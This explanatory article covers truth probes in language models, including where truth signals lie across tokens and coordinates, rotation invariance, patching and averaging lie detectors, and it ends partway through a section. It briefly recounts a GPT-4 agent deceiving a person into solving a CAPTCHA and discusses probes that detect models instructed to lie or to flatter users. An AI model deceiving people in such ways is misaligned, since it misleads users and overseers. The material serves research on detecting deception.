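# Sparse or dense: how truth is represented across the tokens and dimensions of language models

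## Activations, probes and the different meanings of "sparse"

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To do this it computes many intermediate values, called activations, which anyone running the model can record. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to guess whether a statement is true. Researchers run the model on hundreds or thousands of statements known to be true or false, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. On simple factual statements the guesses are often right, so the activations must differ in some way between true and false statements, and this difference is the truth signal.

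Such probes matter because a model's output can be a poor guide to the information inside it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4. An agent built on the model wrote in its scratchpad that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a vision-impaired human. A reliable probe would not depend on what the agent told people.

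It is harder to locate the truth signal than to show that it exists. A seven-word sentence produces tens of thousands of numbers in every layer of a mid-sized model. Some papers describe the truth signal in these numbers as sparse and others as dense, but part of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things.

### What a model holds for one statement

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and the full stop make one token, "The city of Riga is in Latvia." has eight tokens, though real models may split a name like Riga. A lookup table gives each token a starting list of d numbers, and the lists then go through a stack of layers.

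*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, in terms of running sums. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A token's d numbers after a given layer are its activation vector, and each number is a coordinate. Small models have a few hundred coordinates per token and the largest have tens of thousands. A model with seven or eight billion parameters commonly has d = 4,096 and 32 layers. In such a model, the Riga sentence produces a table of 8 rows and 4,096 columns after each layer, which is 32,768 numbers per layer and about a million across all layers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) writes the table as an L × d matrix, where L is the number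 of tokens.

A layer has two parts. Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For token i, a head computes a value vector from each token j, mixes these vectors with weights A_ij that sum to one, and adds a linear transform of the mixture to the activation vector of token i:

v_j = W_V x_j,  r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,  output_i = W_O r_i

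In models that generate text, A_ij is zero whenever j comes after i, so information flows only forwards. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and "The city of Riga is in Peru" have the same first six tokens, so the model computes exactly the same activation vectors for those tokens in both. No probe can distinguish the two statements from these vectors. The activations can differ only at the country and the tokens after it.

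The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the coordinates, applies a fixed non-linear function to each sum, and adds a weighted combination of the results to the activation vector. Each sum, together with its non-linear function, is called a neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the activation vector has coordinates, so about 16,000 in the example. People sometimes call the coordinates neurons too, but a neuron in this sense belongs to a single layer, while the coordinates are shared by all layers.

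Whatever a layer adds to the sum stays there until a later layer subtracts it, so a signal that first appears in layer 12 is still present in layer 20 by default.

### Linear probes, and two ways to fit one

A linear probe scores an activation vector h by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant:

score(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The weights form a vector w with as many entries as h, so they define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Most truth probes use only one row of the table, usually the one for the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count this practice among the field's flawed assumptions.

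One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets fills the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. The Latvia sentence has the label y = 1 (true) and the Peru sentence y = 0 (false). Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and fits the weights w to give the known labels the highest probability. Each training step adds a small multiple of (y − p)h, summed over the statements, to w. This moves the weights towards the Latvia vector and away from the Peru vector, each in proportion to the error in its current prediction. Most users add a penalty on the size of the weights. An L2 penalty keeps them all small, while an L1 penalty makes many of them exactly zero.

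The alternative involves no optimisation at all. Average the activation vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Subtracting the vectors from a single pair would be a bad idea, because the difference between the Latvia and Peru vectors contains everything that distinguishes Latvia from Peru. Across many cities, with each country appearing in both true and false sentences, those differences largely cancel, leaving what true statements have in common.

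Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and falsehood adds (−1, 0). Another property of the sentence, such as how famous the city is, adds (2, 2) for half of the cities and (−2, −2) for the rest, regardless of truth. True statements then sit at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which this imaginary model stores truth. But the first coordinate is positive for one true group and one false group, so a threshold at zero misclassifies half the cases. Logistic regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), because the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. This direction is 45 degrees from the truth direction because its second weight cancels the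 effect of fame.

Marks and Tegmark make this argument in general form. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the separator with the widest margin, which tilts away from the truth direction whenever another varying feature overlaps with that direction. Their own method, mass-mean probing, uses θ as the candidate truth direction. When the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, it scores them by θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors around their class means. In the example, if we add a little noise so that Σ has an inverse, Σ⁻¹ maps (2, 0) to a vector almost exactly parallel to (1, −1). The method therefore gives both a good classifier, Σ⁻¹θ, and a good candidate for the truth direction, θ, but these are generally different vectors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*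 (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) also separates the two tasks, using a logistic probe with an L2 penalty to classify and class means to find directions for changing the model's behaviour.

A probe can also classify well when it has too few training examples to give a stable direction. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from synthetic stories. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With eight stories on each side, the median AUROC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. Yet two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate sets of eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 128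 stories, the AUROC reached 0.985 or more and the cosine similarity 0.91 to 0.93. A list of a model's "truth coordinates" based on the largest weights of one probe trained on few examples may therefore be unreliable.

### Four things to count

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use "sparse" to mean that few of a statement's tokens, the rows of the table, carry a relevant signal. They divide the Riga sentence into "The city of Riga is in", which has no truth value yet, and "Latvia", the actualized part, which completes the claim and makes it true or false. A probe that selects the informative tokens can still put weight on all 4,096 coordinates of each one.

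Other work counts columns, meaning the coordinates a probe needs, or counts the neurons or attention heads that write into them. These are separate counts too. A single neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector normally has nonzero entries in all d coordinates, so a signal from one neuron can be spread over the whole activation vector one step later.

A third usage comes from work on dictionaries of features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, state the idea formally. A layer has m feature vectors f₁, …, f_m, and any activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them with non-negative coefficients:

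x ≈ α₁f₁ + … + α_k f_k, with k much smaller than d

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn such a dictionary from recorded activations. Each dictionary entry, together with its strength, is called a latent. Deng and colleagues examined layers in four small BERT models and found that all of them were sparse in this sense by their preferred measure, with the first and last layers the sparsest. The hypothesis is about how many latents are active on one input, so it doesn't specify how many relate to truth. A dictionary could have one latent for true claims about cities, another for true claims about medicines and hundreds more, each active on few inputs. Truth would then be spread across all of them.

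The last count is the number of independent directions. One vector w may separate true from false across all kinds of statements, or different kinds may need different vectors. Marks and Tegmark plotted city statements and their negations ("The city of Riga is not in Latvia") from layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, and found that the axis separating true from false in one set was roughly perpendicular to the axis in the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad go further and reject the assumption that true and false are opposite ends of one axis, so they fit separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither.

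None of these numbers determines the others, as two imaginary models with d = 4 illustrate. Model A adds (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 to the activation vector of the country token if the statement is true, subtracts it if the statement is false, and does nothing at other tokens. Model B marks truth at both the country token and the full stop, using the first coordinate for plain statements and the second for negated ones.

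| Count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the signal, out of 8 in the plain Riga sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Coordinates with the signal, out of 4 | 4 | 1 per kind of statement, 2 in all |
| Latents, if the dictionary contains exactly these vectors | 1 | 2 |
| Independent directions | 1 | 2 |

Is the truth signal sparser in A or in B? The question has no answer until someone says what to count.

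### Rotating a direction

Counting coordinates needs a rule for weights that are small without being zero. One common measure is the participation ratio of a vector:

PR(w) = (Σ wᵢ²)² / Σ wᵢ⁴

If k entries have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k, so it works as an effective number of coordinates, from 1 to d. For model A's direction, w = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, the squares sum to 1 and the fourth powers to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The ratio is therefore 4, the maximum for four coordinates, which makes the direction as dense as possible.

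Now describe the same space with different axes. The matrix

R = ½ ×
[ 1  1  1  1 ]
[ 1 −1  1 −1 ]
[ 1  1 −1 −1 ]
[ 1 −1 −1  1 ]

is a rotation: it preserves all lengths and angles. It sends w to (1, 0, 0, 0), whose participation ratio is 1. Take a true statement with activation vector (2, 1, 0, 1) and a false one with (0, −1, −2, 1). Their scores under w are 2 and −1. After the rotation the two vectors are (2, 0, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 0, 2), and the probe (1, 0, 0, 0) gives them 2 and −1 again. This holds for every vector, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any rotation. Every score stays as it was, and with the scores the accuracy and the AUROC. The truth signal went from maximally dense to maximally sparse, and nothing about the separation of true from false changed.

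Only the coordinate count depends on the axes, so a rotation R does not change the other three counts. The number of tokens stays the same because each token is a row and R acts within rows. The number of independent directions stays the same because a rotation cannot make two directions coincide. The number of active latents also stays the same, because the dictionary rotates along with the activations.

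As a baseline, a random direction in d dimensions has a participation ratio of about d/3. This is because its entries behave like draws from a bell curve, for which the average fourth power is three times the square of the average square. With d = 4,096, the baseline is about 1,365. A ratio of several hundred is lower than chance alone would produce, so it isn't evidence that the signal is spread unusually widely over the vector.

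A sparse probe does not prove that the representation is sparse. Suppose the signal is equally strong in all 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise, and that for a probe using all of them, each class mean lies 16 noise standard deviations from the midpoint. A probe that uses only k coordinates keeps a fraction √(k/4096) of that separation. With one coordinate, it reaches 60% accuracy. With 64, it keeps one eighth of the separation, or two standard deviations, and reaches 97.7%. Any other 64 coordinates would work as well, but a researcher who found one such probe might well report that truth is represented in only 1.6% of the coordinates.

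### When the axes mean something

Coordinate counts are informative if the model gives its axes a special role. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that some part of the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. Neurons have a privileged basis because their non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating before the function is applied can give a different result from rotating afterward. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is (1, 0). Rotating that output by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), but rotating the inputs by the same angle first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating a layer's neurons therefore changes the model. Tokens and attention patterns also have privileged bases. It makes sense to count how many neurons carry a signal, and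 also how many heads, since each head has its own attention pattern.

The residual stream is different, at least on paper. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a matrix and returns its output through another. Rotate the stream and counter-rotate all those matrices, and the model computes the same function as before. Normalisation, which rescales each activation vector before a layer uses it, is the one step that might spoil this. *ARO* (2026) sets out why the form in many recent models, RMSNorm, does not. It divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which no rotation changes, so the invariance is exact as long as the token embeddings, all layers and the output matrix share one rotation. (Learned gains for each coordinate have to go into the neighbouring matrices first.)

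Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the matrices of a 200-million-parameter model by a random rotation. The loss changed by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. If the axes are arbitrary, a feature should spread across all the coordinates, with about 1/√d of its magnitude in each, or 1/64 for d = 4,096.

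*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives similar evidence by comparing nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, that differ only in their random starting point. Their residual-stream axes are related by what look like random rotations. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy fails completely on another, with negative explained variance, but applying a single rotation matrix raises the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. A list of truth coordinates from one training run should therefore be useless for another, even if both models represent truth in the same way.

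Trained models do not quite fit the theory. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer of their model, out of 1,280. They also measured kurtosis, a test for heavy tails that needs no threshold and equals 3 for arbitrary axes. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation returned it almost exactly to 3. The outliers persisted after a change of normalisation, and experiments with rotated bases gave evidence against rounding error as the cause. That left the Adam optimiser as the main remaining candidate, since it rescales the update for each stored weight separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that small models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent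 do not develop the privileged axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also attributes the effect to Adam.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites experiments in which setting the outliers to zero significantly lowered performance on downstream tasks. So coordinates of the residual stream have some meaning in practice, and a coordinate-sparse probe might pick up something real about a trained model, or it might equally pick up a side effect of the optimiser. The 2023 experiments give some support to the second reading, because models trained with a separate random rotation at every read and write had almost no outliers and performed as well as the ordinary model. A count of neurons is easier to justify than a count of coordinates.

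### Readable, used, and found nowhere else

When a probe on some set of tokens, neurons or coordinates works well, its accuracy supports the claim that the signal is readable there, but not that the model uses the signal there or that the signal is found nowhere else.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the location, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In one of their examples, a small GPT was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" relative to the player to move. The activations had contained the information all along, but the first labels did not match how the model encoded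 it. Even when a probe scores well, part of what it picks up from activations may be vocabulary. In the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, a scorer that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and no language model, separated "truthfulness" from "lying" with an AUROC of 0.834.

Showing that a model uses a signal requires changing the signal and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2 models to label Spanish–English translations as true or false, and shifted the activations at a few chosen tokens along a probe's direction. Their measure of effect is 0 if the shift changes nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The logistic and mass-mean probes were about equally accurate on these translations. On the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions from the city statements, logistic regression scored 0.13 for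 turning false into true, and the mass-mean direction scored 0.77. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. Probes of similar accuracy can therefore differ about sixfold in their effect on a model's output, though apparently not in every model.

In the same intervention experiments, a mass-mean direction computed from text unrelated to facts, which differed only in whether the final word was likely or unlikely, still scored 0.70 on the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because true translations also tend to be probable ones. Changing the output by intervening on a direction therefore shows that the direction matters to the model, but further controls are needed to show that it represents truth.

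In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared latents flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The ordering held up in a stricter test that used one half of the statements for ranking and the other half for removal, but the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

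A single probe can also work across many questions even when steering along a shared direction doesn't improve the answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas recorded Llama 3.1 8B as it reasoned step by step, and labelled each activation vector by whether inserting it into a run without reasoning produced the right answer. Within a task, a single linear probe predicted the label on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84. They then rotated the model's last activation vector before the answer towards a direction built from class means. Using a separate direction for each question raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, but using the average of those directions over a task left it at 46%.

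*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the tokens over the objects influence the answer, even though a linear probe can barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count is easy to read from the same tokens, but they no longer affect the answer.

The claim that a signal is found nowhere else is the one people most often make without evidence, since "the probe works at layer 15" is easily mistaken for "truth is at layer 15". *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) provides a counterexample on a task other than truth. A probe with access to all 4,096 coordinates of the Chameleon-7B model distinguished two kinds of task with an accuracy of 1.000 at each of the 32 layers. Someone who had tested only layer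 5 could have wrongly concluded that the signal was specific to that layer. Residual streams make such results likely, because information stays in the sum until something removes it.

Supporting the claim that a signal can be read from only one place requires fitting new probes on everything outside that place and finding that they fail. If they succeed, the signal is redundant, meaning it can also be read elsewhere. Redundancy also makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the signal in a particular place. If removing the signal from that place leaves the output unchanged, the model may never have used it there, or another copy may have supplied the answer.

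## Which tokens carry the truth signal

Information flows only forwards, so no token before "Latvia" can carry the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Attention can copy the signal from "Latvia" to any later token, and only experiments can show which tokens carry it in a given model.

### Expectations before the answer

When the model writes the answer itself, a signal related to truth can appear before the answer. For example, once the model has read "What is the capital of South Carolina?", its activations may already reflect how likely it is to answer correctly.

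Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on 4,000 questions from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. Three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters gave six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and five by random sampling. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether any of the six would be correct, with an AUROC between 0.915 and 0.945. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar signal for 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone predicts success on these tasks better than chance, so the paper also fits its probe after removing the part of each of the 2,560 coordinates that is linearly predictable from prompt length.

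A probe can reach a high AUROC at this position without any information about the particular answer. Suppose a model is correct 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that only separates the easy questions from the hard ones then reaches an AUROC of 0.90. If we sample two answers to one question and only one is correct, this probe must give both the same score, because both follow the same prompt. The probe measures the model's expected accuracy on the question, which can persist in later tokens alongside any signal about the answer itself.

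### Swapping activations between a true and a false prompt

Marks and Tegmark looked for the important positions by patching, which means running a model on one text while replacing some of its activations with those from another. Their prompt contains two labelled examples, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and the words "This statement is:". A second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true.

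They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the Toronto prompt and stored every activation vector. Then they ran it repeatedly on the Chicago prompt, each time replacing one vector with its stored counterpart and letting the later layers compute from there. For each run they recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word. A large value means that replacing that one vector is enough to push the model towards calling a false statement true.

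Swapping vectors changed the verdict in three places: the city name, the last word of the statement together with its full stop, and the end of the prompt. The first and third are unsurprising. Swapping the vectors at the city name amounts to changing the city, and the vectors at the end of the prompt already contain the verdict, since the model's output matrix turns them directly into words such as "true" and "TRUE". The last word, "Canada", and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so swapping their vectors could change the verdict only if information about the whole statement had reached them. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that this information is the statement's truth value.

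Their later experiments support this, since probes on the full stop separate true statements from false ones even when the model isn't asked to judge them. The truth signal was also clearer at the full stop than at the last word. When they plotted the directions of greatest variation at the last word, statements sometimes clustered by that word, with all those ending in "China" together whether true or not.

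Patching one vector at a time shows where a single change is enough to move the output. It can miss a signal stored in several places, because the other copies still come from the original prompt. Positions where patching had little effect in this experiment may therefore still contain a readable truth signal. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models gathered information at the full stop for both city statements and Spanish–English translations, but the 70-billion-parameter model did so only for the city statements.

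The choice of final punctuation mark seems to matter little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared prompts ending in a full stop with prompts ending in a colon and found closely aligned truth directions, especially in later layers. The punctuation token is probably useful because it comes right after the completed claim and has little content of its own.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason why a model would pass the truth of a finished sentence on to later tokens. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so knowing whether the last statement was true helps to predict the next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from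 false linearly, which lowered its prediction error. Experiments on pretrained language models gave results consistent with this account. If this account is right, training rewards a model for making a statement's truth available to later tokens and does not favour keeping the signal at a single token.

### Probes at every position of a reply

Marks and Tegmark used short statements that end with the decisive word. Chatbot replies are longer, and the answer may come well before the end. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) mapped the truth signal across such replies.

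They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions from ten datasets in free text, labelled each reply as correct or wrong, and excluded refusals. The exact answer tokens are those that, if changed, would alter whether the reply is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". When simple matching could not find these tokens, they used a language model to extract them, with up to five attempts per reply, and dropped the reply if this failed. At each position they fitted a separate logistic probe with an L2 penalty and chose its layer using validation data. The probes used a layer's feed-forward output, but preliminary tests on the residual stream and on attention heads showed no significant difference.

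The resulting pattern was similar for nearly all models and datasets. AUROC was high just after the prompt and fell as the reply went on. It then rose to its highest level at the exact answer tokens and partly recovered towards the end of the reply. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral model:

| Dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Token after it | Last token of reply |
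|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA with source texts | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Natural Questions with source texts | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Movies (who played a role) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Winobias (pronouns, gender bias) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Winogrande (pronouns, common sense) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
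| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| IMDB (sentiment of reviews) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Reading the last exact answer token instead of the last token of the reply adds 0.10 on average, and between 0.04 and 0.18 on individual datasets. The token after the answer is nearly as good, and slightly better on four datasets. The peak is therefore at least two tokens wide, which is expected if attention copies the signal forwards.

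The first and last columns have almost the same mean, but on all five datasets of factual questions except HotpotQA with source texts, a probe does better before the model starts its reply than after it finishes. By the end of the reply, the activation vector has to support whatever the model is writing at that point, and a linear probe recovers less information about the answer from it than the activations contained a few tokens earlier.

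The gain from choosing the right token varies more between datasets for the base models. For the base Llama model, it reaches 0.32 on Winobias (from an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.91). Although the signal usually peaks at the answer, the last token of the reply scores slightly higher than the last exact answer token on the Movies questions for both base models. For the base Mistral model on MNLI, the end of the question scores 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the last exact answer token.

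A probe on the answer tokens may partly detect the model's confidence in the answer. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability that the base Mistral model gave to any exact answer token predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, and the probe on the last of those tokens reaches 0.84. But confidence cannot explain all of the probe's performance, since on Winobias the same probability scores 0.58 and the probe 0.89.

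### Where the evidence comes from

A probe that works at "Columbia" shows that a signal is readable there, but the evidence behind it may come from elsewhere, because whether Columbia is the right answer depends on the question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traced where the signal comes from in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

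In their running example, a question about South Carolina's capital, the exact question tokens are "South Carolina" (the subject) and "capital" (the property), and the exact answer token is "Columbia". They first estimated how much the attention weights from question tokens to answer tokens contributed to a probe's prediction. The estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher, so for many replies the question seemed to contribute almost nothing.

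They followed this up with attention knockout. For a probe that reads layer k, they set the attention from all later tokens to the exact question tokens to zero in layers 1 to k:

A_l(i, E_Q) = 0 for every layer l ≤ k and every token i after E_Q

Here E_Q stands for the exact question tokens. The model still processes "South Carolina", but no later token can take information from it. Luo and colleagues call the signal for that reply question-anchored if the probe's prediction flips and answer-anchored if it stays the same. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens instead had little effect.

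This test alone would be weak evidence for two mechanisms. The researchers sorted replies by whether a prediction flips, so the groups will differ in how far the prediction moved. Two further tests don't have this problem.

In the token patching test, they took replies that had been correct and replaced the question's subject with one from another question, leaving the answer unchanged. The answer "Columbia", for example, might now follow a question about a different state. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored replies than for answer-anchored ones. In the answer-only test, they deleted the question and ran the model on its own answer. Predictions shifted substantially for question-anchored replies and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

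Question-anchored replies are also more often correct and tend to concern better-known subjects than answer-anchored replies do. This may be because a model can check an answer against the question only if it has stored the relevant fact. Without that fact, it would have to rely on the answer's own text, perhaps its wording or how familiar the name is. A separate probe on the unmodified activations distinguished the two kinds of reply with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93 for three of the models.

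One of their robustness checks complicates the name "answer-anchored". They repeated the knockout with probes on the final token of the reply, the last exact answer token, and the token just before the exact answer, and found the same trends at all three. But the token just before the answer, "is" in "It is Columbia", cannot contain information about Columbia. If a prediction at "is" doesn't change under the knockout, it must rest on the remaining words of the question, on the opening of the reply, or on a default that the probe gives to most inputs. Some of the predictions that count as answer-anchored at the later tokens may also rest on these rather than on the answer itself.

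The result is clearer for question-anchored replies, where the evidence comes from combining the question with the answer, and attention has to bring the two together at the token the probe uses. Luo and colleagues also trained factors that strengthen or weaken the attention from answer tokens to question tokens, depending on which kind of signal a reply seemed to have. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from the 0.70 of an ordinary probe on the last exact answer token to 0.79 on Natural Questions, and from 0.78 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. The extra trained parameters may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that the signal at the answer token depends partly on how much information attention carries to it.

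### Averaging over the whole reply

Some successful lie detectors average their scores over an entire reply, which should bury the truth signal if it were readable at only one or two tokens. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a logistic probe on Llama-3.3-70B that scores every token of a reply and takes the mean. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), which rebuilt the design on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, reports that the original probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on a test in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie.

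The training data helps explain why averaging works. Each pair of examples has the same reply, a true fact with its last five words cut off. Only the system prompt differs, telling the model to be honest in one case and deceptive in the other. Every token of the reply can attend to that instruction, so every token can carry the difference between the two cases. Averaging over the tokens then reduces noise and loses little signal. In Bajwa and Poesio's version, a difference-of-means probe averaged over the reply scored 0.992 on AI Liar, a small test of 54 examples that also pairs identical replies with different instructions.

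Bajwa and Poesio's result was much worse on the role-playing test, where the honest and deceptive replies contain different words. The best probe, again an average over the reply, reached 0.706. They suspect that model size explains the gap between this score and Apollo's 0.964.

They also trained probes for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, and these data bear more directly on factual truth. For example, a supposed professor writes that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in" followed by either "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan". The ranking of the probes reversed on these data. A difference-of-means probe on the last token did best on a new domain, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the probes that averaged over the reply did worst. A probe that learned how to weight the tokens stayed competitive, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on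 the country.

So these results are compatible with a truth signal that peaks at the answer, because an instruction to deceive affects the whole reply, while the correctness of a one-word answer depends on that word. A detector that averages over tokens may be picking up the effect of the instruction, so its success is little evidence that the truth of individual claims is spread across the tokens.

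Sadeghi and Becker ran a more direct test on answers to TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared a probe on the last token of each answer with a probe fitted to the average of all the answer's activation vectors. The last-token probe scored between 0.957 and 0.969, depending on the model, and the probe fitted to the average scored only 0.007 to 0.016 lower.

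Averaging over tokens lowered the AUROC by at most 0.016, which would be surprising if only one token carried the signal. As a rough calculation, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to class means about 2.5 standard deviations apart, assuming normally distributed noise. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, only one carries the signal, and all ten have equally strong, independent noise. Averaging divides the gap between the means by 10 but the noise only by √10, which leaves a separation of about 0.8 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.71.

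The calculation could be misleading if the other tokens have little noise along the probe's direction, because averaging would then reduce the probe's accuracy less. True and false answers in TruthfulQA may also differ in style from the first word onward. Still, the result is hard to explain if only the last token carries the signal.

Sadeghi and Becker also scored every token with the direction they had fitted at the last token, and took the highest score. This lowered performance by 0.05 to 0.10. The drop may be partly because the maximum picks up stray high scores, but they conclude that a direction fitted at the last token doesn't transfer to scoring every token. Even if the signal is present throughout an answer, its form may differ from token to token.

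### Concentration, or a peak on a plateau

Orgad and colleagues conclude that information about truthfulness is "highly localized in specific generated tokens", but their curves support a more limited claim. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the mean AUROC above chance is 0.37 at the last exact answer token, 0.28 at the end of the question and 0.27 at the last token of the reply. Roughly three quarters of the above-chance performance is therefore available at positions that contain none of the answer's words. The signal seems to be spread across tokens and strongest at the answer. The base Llama model on Winobias fits the idea of concentration better, with an AUROC of 0.59 at the last token and 0.91 at the answer, so the strength of the signal outside the answer depends on the model and the task.

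The signal in the plateau may differ from the signal at the peak. Before the answer, it can only be an expectation of whether the model will answer correctly. After the answer, it could be a copy of the signal from the answer token, the earlier expectation, or both. AUROC on one reply per question cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a model is more likely to answer correctly when a question is easy for it.

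Comparing several answers to the same question can show whether a probe detects more than an expectation the model formed at the end of the prompt. That expectation is the same for every answer, so a probe that picks out the correct one must be using information about the answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and chose the one that the probe scored highest. Accuracy rose on all three datasets they tried, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, including questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. The signal at the exact answer tokens is therefore at least partly about the answer itself.

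They ran this test only with the best-performing probe for each task, which always read the last exact answer token. Repeating the selection with a probe on the final token of the reply would show how much of the plateau after the answer is also specific to the answer. Multiple-instance probes such as sAwMIL learn from the data which tokens to use, so nobody has to mark the answer in advance.

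## Probes that select tokens, compared with probes at a fixed token

A person or another program has to find the exact answer tokens before a probe can use them. Probing the last token avoids that step, but in a long reply the signal has often weakened by the last token. Token-selecting probes receive all the tokens of a statement and learn during training which ones to rely on.

### One label for a whole bag of tokens

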